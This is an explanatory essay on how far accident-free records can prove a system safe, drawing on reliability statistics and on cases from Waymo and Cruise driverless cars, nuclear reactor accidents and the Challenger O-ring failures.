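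After 10 million clean miles, a sceptic and an enthusiast still disagree sharply, though both are reasoning correctly. By 50 million they nearly agree, but only because the bad car is ten times as dangerous as the safe one. If it were 20 percent more dangerous, 50 million clean miles would raise the middle assessor's confidence that the car is safe from 50 to about 52 percent.

### The limits for software

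Under Laplace's prior, the chance that the next m trials will all succeed is also simple to calculate: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A machine that has worked n times therefore has only about an even chance of working another n times. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the equivalent result for software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts out knowing almost nothing about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another thousand are roughly even. To be confident of a billion hours, that person needs either more than a billion hours of operation or very strong grounds for confidence from elsewhere.

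Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the other grounds in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating it takes three billion clean hours, or 34 years with 10,000 computers running non-stop. Programmers can instead measure how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, then extend the trend, but they would have to extend it too far to trust the result. Or several teams can write the same program separately, so that the majority overrides a mistake in one version. This helps as much as calculated only if the versions fail independently, and checking that they do takes about as much testing as demonstrating the target directly. The same difficulty arises with backup systems on airliners.

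The target for driverless cars, matching the human death rate, is about 270 times less demanding than the standard for aircraft systems. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death every 3.7 million hours, so a large fleet can hope to show through road driving that it meets the target.

Later researchers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from limited driving without inventing a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a belief she can defend, for instance that she is 80 percent sure the failure rate is below some figure. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after accounting for the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this method to driverless cars and found that limited prior knowledge could still support useful claims. But *Assessing the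 Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports that claims of extreme reliability still require very strong prior beliefs. It suggests gaining some of the needed confidence by adding simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, separate from the machine-learning software.

Trials may not be independent either. A thousand trips down one sunny street provide less evidence than a thousand different trips. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this and finds that, counterintuitively, some failures in the record can let confidence grow towards certainty. This is because a record with no failures may only mean that every test was in effect the same.

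### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest driverless record belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
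|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo produced these figures itself. The crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Its researchers, who have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

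They also raised the human injury rate on the assumption that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82 percent. The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The smallest is in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 against an expected 169. These make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

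The benchmark is still a rough match. Waymo could not adjust it for time of day, and it represents all drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles, that used newer cars as the comparison and still found a 90 percent reduction in injury claims. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

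The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles, according to The Drive, and Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often, according to TechSpot. Austin was the only city where their rate was slightly higher, and the data there covered very little driving. This is better evidence than a company's own analysis, though IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American companies must report crashes but not miles. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

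### What the record cannot yet settle

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that doesn't show that Waymo has matched human drivers on deaths. Their figure required a record with no deaths, and Waymo cars have already been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody would blame the software for that, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which stopped vehicles were hit. That rate also covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles, so it isn't the right comparison for taxis on city streets.

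Waymo says it has not driven enough to show whether its death rate differs from that of human drivers, and it does not report deaths separately. It had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, its true rate of such crashes is very likely below a sixth of the human rate.

That makes a lower death rate likely too, since most things that kill people on the road also injure many others. The inference could be wrong if software causes rare kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers do not. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused the original crashes, so the simulations did not test for errors that only software would make.

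### What a software change does to the record

Waymo changes its cars' software every few weeks and adds up the miles from all the versions, which the argument so far has treated as one machine. Waymo argues that smaller samples would have less statistical power, and that researchers also pool several manufacturers when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo has prevented injuries so far. Whether the version released last week is safe is a different question, and Waymo says it relies on separate tests to answer it.

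A new software version can introduce illegal behaviour, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, this method interacted badly with a long-standing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, but the software would then register it as blocking the bus and drive it past the stop arm. Waymo traced this behaviour to that release alone.

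NHTSA reported that the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the faulty version covered perhaps 15 million miles before Waymo began replacing it. If it had killed no one over that distance, the rule of three would have ruled out only death rates above about eighteen times the human rate. The other hundred million miles came from software that did not behave this way. The fault would not have shown up in the crash statistics either, because none of the cars hit anybody.

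Waymo responded quickly when its driverless cars illegally passed school buses, but its software update did not end the violations. It noticed the first case on 22 September, found the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more violations that November after the update. According to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), the district had counted 23 by late January, some of them after Waymo's formal recall in December.

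At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers do not set a high standard here. The software's question was the right one, but the worker's answer was wrong, and no update to fix the August fault could have corrected it.

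NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. The August release had spread the fault across the fleet, and the quick update then spread a partial repair in the same way. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the lack of citations is hard to interpret without knowing how many school buses the cars encountered.

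### Cruise

The remote worker in Michigan was part of Waymo's organisation, and a different company running the same cars could have a different record. The clearest case of an organisation damaging its record is Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car braked and stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over to the kerb. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again, and she suffered severe injuries.

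Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met several regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only video that ended with the first stop, and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to show the full video over poor internet connections, and had not mentioned the dragging because they expected the video to show it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing misrepresentation and the danger to the public. Cruise's written report to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and the next month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

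In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that the software fault would lead to a similar accident with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which gave them between a 5 and a 40 percent chance of having even one such accident. A clean record up to 1 October would therefore have been very weak evidence that the software was free of the fault. Engineers could correct the software within weeks. Regulators had a harder problem, because they could no longer assume that Cruise's crash reports described everything that had happened.

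### When an old record still counts

A safety record is evidence about a particular design, used by a particular organisation under particular conditions, to the extent that the organisation reports honestly. If any of these changes, people need a reason to think the old results still apply. An Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 partly because engineers had reused software with a good record on a slower rocket.

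Waymo is changing several conditions at once. Its published comparison covers city streets in five places without appreciable snow. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, where it snows, and was fitting a newer generation of its system to a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. It also plans to open in London, where traffic drives on the left. Much of what the older cars learned about pedestrians or red lights will presumably transfer, but nobody can tell from the 271 million miles how much.

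Assessors can put rough numbers on this. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts out 80 percent confident that a vehicle meets its target and 90 percent confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The vehicle then handles 200 situations in the new conditions without failing. With no earlier record, her confidence is 84.4 percent. If the vehicle had also handled 1,000 situations without failing under the old conditions, her confidence would be about 89.9 percent, and further evidence from those conditions would add almost nothing. Her remaining doubt is largely about whether the new conditions are worse, and only results from the new conditions can reduce it.

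A company can collect those results a little at a time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such scheme, by Peter Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping". A few cars first drive a distance short enough to keep the chance of an accident low. If nothing goes wrong, those miles justify a somewhat larger fleet, which gathers evidence faster. The calculation still assumes that the company has correctly reported which failures occurred, and after a software update the company has to collect part of the evidence again.

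## Nuclear reactors: few accidents and unshared warnings

Nuclear operators gather safety evidence far more slowly than a driverless taxi company, which can add a million miles to its record within days. The world has a little over 400 power reactors. The operating years of all power reactors since the 1950s add up to about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents have melted or destroyed a large part of a reactor core at a power station: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

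Reactors also differ more than airliners of one type do, so experience with one may not apply to the next. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980), George Low, who had managed the Apollo spacecraft project, pointed out that NASA had built and run a single system, while the nuclear industry had several reactor suppliers and many designers and operators. He thought this variety mattered most in the piping, valves and electrical controls. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, describes American reactors as following one basic design. Both descriptions can be right, since plants with similar cores may have very different plumbing and control rooms, and the trouble at Three Mile Island began in the plumbing.

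### Estimating accidents that have not happened

Early estimates of the risk differed widely. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. In the 1960s, a contractor with little operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, fell between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion.

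Probabilistic risk assessment does this more systematically. It estimates accident frequency from the failure rates of parts and actions, for which engineers do have data. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. An event tree starts from the leak and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. In the simplest case, the core melts if emergency cooling fails and otherwise survives.

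A fault tree then works backwards from the failure of emergency cooling to its possible causes. Suppose there are two pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if both run off one power supply, which fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing emergency cooling is about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. The core melts by this route about once in 900,000 reactor-years (0.001 × 0.0011). An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would have estimated once in ten million reactor-years.

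The first full assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of American reactors that year. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed some 60 people, who examined thousands of possible accident paths over three years. They estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors running. They expected most melts to kill nobody, and considered an accident that killed a thousand people about as likely as a meteor doing so. They admitted that nobody could prove they had included every path, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

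Such low figures depend on failures being independent, as they do with backups on airliners. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) explains that nuclear engineers assume the barriers around a reactor fail independently because the barriers work on different physical principles.

Critics attacked the study so strongly that the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, the panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The panel also criticised the executive summary for ignoring the uncertainty in the numbers. The NRC disowned the summary early in 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

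The Three Mile Island accident restored the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and the accident involved both. The NRC's licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the agency had not systematically used the study in those reviews. The study had been more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk.

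### How many accidents have there been?

By 1975, American reactors of the types in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, this ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, a limit 300 times higher than the study's estimate. The world's record is now a hundred times longer. Dividing the number of accidents by 20,000 reactor-years gives the observed frequency, which depends on what counts as an accident:

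| What is counted | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release (Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents that melted or destroyed much of a core (adds Three Mile Island) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Cores melted or destroyed (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| As above, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980 | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

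At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect one accident so far. Three or more would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the three that have occurred are only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Counting the five melted cores separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because one tsunami caused three of them. Rasmussen's team also allowed for an error of about a factor of five either way in its accident probabilities, so its range extends to one in 4,000. Its estimate was also for American water-cooled designs, which Chernobyl's reactor did not resemble.

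Experts who compared the study with experience disagreed partly because they counted different things. Lewis's panel thought the study had greatly understated its margin of error. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology* named after the study's report number, argued that the study's core-melt figure could not be too low. The paper drew on American commercial reactors, similar reactors worldwide, and a third set that added the US Navy's. Naval reactors add many years of operation, but they are smaller and one organisation runs them under its own rules, so it is unclear how far their record applies to civilian plants.

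The President's Commission reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the study's own figures should have led people to expect an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. The commission was presumably thinking of the small leak that began the accident, which the study considered far more likely than a core melt. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in 400 reactor-years is only 0.02.

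### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Water escaped through the valve and the pressure fell, but the water level in the tank rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. The operators apparently took the high level to mean the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the event had no serious consequences.

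Several people saw that the incident could have been much worse. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been running at full power, water would quite possibly have stopped covering the core. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the same problem. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox that April, and the company took nine months to reply. Neither the company nor the NRC told the other plants what operators should do. The company also didn't tell its customers that these valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

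On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, with the reactor close to full power. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the light was based only on the control system's signal to close it. The plant's owners had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. Aircraft makers already had a rule against this kind of indirect indicator. Willis Hawkins of Lockheed told the National Academy of Engineering that aircraft makers put the switch for a warning light at the lock itself, never at the motor that drives it.

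The operators saw the water level rise and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, worked out what had happened at Three Mile Island from a television report. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls his disbelief that the staff at Three Mile Island had not known about the Davis-Besse event. The manufacturer and the regulator had not passed the warnings on. A notice might not have been enough, though, because analysts without a nuclear background screened Three Mile Island's reports from other plants, and the training department gave one two-hour class a year on them.

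### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

Chernobyl had RBMK reactors, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite sustains the chain reaction. Water also absorbs neutrons, so if it boiled away, the reaction could speed up. On 30 November 1975, operators at the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, were raising the power after a shutdown when the reaction surged in one part of the core. A fuel channel ruptured and radioactive material escaped. Soviet specialists investigated and recommended changes to the core and the control rods. But Chernobyl's operators did not get a proper account of the accident. The energy ministry ran their plant, while the ministry in charge of the Soviet weapons programme ran the Leningrad plant.

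In 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that inserting the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction instead of slowing it. Each rod had a graphite section attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators withdrew a rod completely, a column of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced this water, which strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core for a few seconds. The effect was small when only a few rods moved, but it could be disastrous when nearly all of them entered together.

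The reactor's chief designer told the other plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. According to a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, nobody imposed the limit and people apparently forgot the matter. Many seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

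These conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, when the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The Ignalina finding had been passed between ministries, unlike most of what the Leningrad investigation found, but the notice only announced a future rule and did not order any changes.

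### Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water over the flood wall at Blayais, a plant on the Gironde estuary in south-western France. The water ran through openings into underground rooms and disabled some of the emergency pumps for two of the four reactors, but enough equipment kept working to cool them. The operator, EDF, had already planned to raise the wall but had postponed the work. Afterwards, EDF and the French authorities reviewed flood protection at every French plant, raised walls and sealed openings. Reports of the event circulated abroad, but Japan's regulator did not order a comparable review.

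The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, also had a warning. In 2008, the company received calculations, based on a government panel's assessment of offshore earthquakes, showing that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The ground around the main reactor buildings was 10 metres above the sea, and the plant was designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method and left the defences as they were. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

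The tsunami came four days later and was around 14 metres high. It flooded generators and electrical equipment in the basements, disabling backups that were supposed to fail independently, and three cores melted.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge TEPCO's managers too harshly. They doubted the earthquake assessment behind the calculation, and many alarming estimates turn out to be wrong. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives accused of negligence, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. But the managers had cheaper options than shutting the plant. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have helped against floods of any cause, and the flood at Blayais had shown more than eleven years earlier that flooding could disable several safety systems at once.

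### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's explanation of Three Mile Island leaves less room for learning. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he saw them as inevitable, although they may be rare. Adding backups may not help, since they also add complexity.

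Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied that some organisations, known as high-reliability organisations, run dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. They studied operations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited the good records to technical skill, constant attention to small failures, and workers with enough authority to act on what they know.

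The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case seemed favorable to the high-reliability view, since the military had discipline, money for backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at several bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them before they left the ground.

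Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He also found that organisations learned less from near misses than they could have, because people had reasons to hide failures or play them down. But Leveson and colleagues point out that the same record could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well.

They also criticise the definitions on both sides. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. It therefore does not show that good organisation can overcome tight coupling. Perrow acknowledged that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

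The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse is a problem for Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, his main example. Unforeseeable interactions may explain why a stuck valve confused the operators at Davis-Besse, but not why operators at Three Mile Island were still unprepared for it 18 months later, after engineers had analysed the problem and written it down. Sagan's account of how organisations handle bad news is more useful for explaining why the problem recurred.

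### INPO and WANO

In December 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), largely to spread this kind of information. INPO collects reports of failures, works out which ones matter elsewhere and sends the lessons to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives hear how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Utilities also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could force the others to close.

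In 1989, in response to Chernobyl, operators worldwide set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It also shares reports and organises inspections by staff from other plants, but it works across many countries and has less power to pressure a weak member.

American plants did improve. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s most had fewer than one. INPO probably contributed, but so did stricter NRC rules, better training simulators and more experienced operators, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each of them helped.

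The record on core melts is at most weak evidence that American reactors have become safer. They had one melt in their first 400 or so reactor-years and none in about 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, a single melt would have had about an 8 percent chance of happening in those first 400.

INPO did not prevent another serious failure at Davis-Besse. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks at other plants, the NRC asked operators to check the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. This time the owner had received the warning but put off acting on it. Membership in WANO likewise did not make TEPCO act on its own tsunami calculation.

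### New reactors without a record

Developers are now seeking licences for reactors with little or no operating history. American rules let them demonstrate new safety features by analysis, tests, experience or a combination. They can also build a prototype, and the NRC may then require extra safety features or a more remote site.

In May 2025, for example, the NRC approved a 77-megawatt reactor module from NuScale whose cooling water moves by natural circulation. No plant had ever run one. NuScale had tested the cooling on a scale model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, so it could study failures without risking a meltdown. Such tests can show whether water flows as calculated, but not how real equipment ages or how operators behave over decades.

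In April 2025, Canada's regulator allowed Ontario Power Generation to start building the first BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. The design draws on earlier boiling-water reactors and uses a type of fuel already in commercial service. The licence has three hold points, at which work must stop until the regulator is satisfied with further evidence, so the regulator can act on what it learns before the plant contains any fuel.

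TerraPower's Natrium reactor, planned for Wyoming, differs further from existing plants because it uses liquid sodium as its coolant. NRC staff completed their safety evaluation for its construction permit in December 2025. Part of the case for such reactors comes from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that ran for 30 years. In April 1986, its operators deliberately cut off the normal cooling at full power, with automatic shutdown disabled. The fuel and coolant heated up and expanded, which stopped the chain reaction without damage. The experiment is strong evidence about the physics, but the Idaho reactor produced about 20 megawatts of electricity and Natrium is designed to produce 345, so engineers still have to show that the result applies to the larger reactor.

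A presidential order of May 2025 tells the NRC to create a faster approval route for reactor designs that the Departments of Energy or Defense have tested and shown to work safely, and to review only the risks that commercial use would add. A short test can reveal mistakes in the calculations, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. If ten test reactors each ran for three years without an accident, that would rule out only accident rates above about one per ten reactor-years.

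## The Space Shuttle: the same kind of failure twice

By January 1986 the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times since 1981 and brought every crew home, a record about as short as the one those test reactors would provide. On 28 January, 73 seconds into the 25th flight, Challenger broke up and its crew of seven died. In February 2003 Columbia broke up while returning from orbit, and seven more people died. The fault behind each loss had first appeared on one of the shuttle's first two flights. Engineers had noticed and studied both faults while NASA kept flying the shuttle.

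### Damage to the O-rings

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the trouble to the joint's design. Thiokol had based it on the Titan III, a military rocket with an excellent record. But in the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the pressure off the O-ring, whereas in the shuttle only putty separated the rings from the burning fuel. In a 1977 test, the shuttle's joint opened under pressure instead of closing as calculated. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, warned in 1978 that a leak could be catastrophic. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause serious problems, and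 the basic design did not change.

Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. Once it did, they kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
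| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary rings in two joints between segments, and heat damage to a backup ring | Called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and erosion of its backup | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

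In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and formally reclassified the seal as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Some managers continued to assume that the backup would nearly always work, and documents at both organisations still listed the seal under its old category years later.

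The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Managers blamed a leak test done before launch. They thought its pressure had been too low to reveal a bad seal, so they raised it. But the test itself blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As Marshall raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with damaged nozzle joints went from 12 to 56 to 88 percent.

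Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, had imposed the launch constraint and had the authority to waive it. He told the commission that it obliged him to check before each flight whether the latest damage was still within past experience. That December Thiokol's project director asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drawn up the reasons for closing it, testified that the idea had come from Marshall. When the commission asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still working on, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the listing a clerical error, but it led to nobody raising the constraint at the final reviews.

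### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had O-rings at 53°F. Thiokol had since tested how well the rubber sprang back to follow the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster, the backup ring was unlikely to seal unless it did so within about a third of a second.

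On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that they would not recommend launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that under this rule they might have to wait until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the recovered parts, answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

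Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, who had presented the recommendation to wait, changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. He later testified that the company had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove the motor would not work. The senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. The next morning a seal failed in the right booster.

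Thiokol and NASA had data that would have helped Boisjoly. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings and found no pattern by temperature. The commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

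The stronger leak test complicates this, because all four cold flights came after Marshall introduced it in those joints. But among the fifteen flights after that change, all four cold ones had the damage, compared with only two of the eleven warm ones. This was good evidence that cold made damage more likely, but it could not show whether a joint would fail completely at 31°F, the commission's figure for the temperature of Challenger's joints.

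### What 24 successes could prove

By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent. People at NASA disagreed widely about how far below that limit the true rate was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked for their estimates and reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that they ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

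| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |

The successful flights gave little reason to prefer the engineers' estimate over the managers', since a clean record was likely under either. But a single loss made the managers' figure almost impossible to believe.

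Better evidence was available before the accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Every shuttle flight used two of these rockets. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. Carrying a crew might lead engineers to take more care, but it does not by itself make a rocket a thousand times more reliable.

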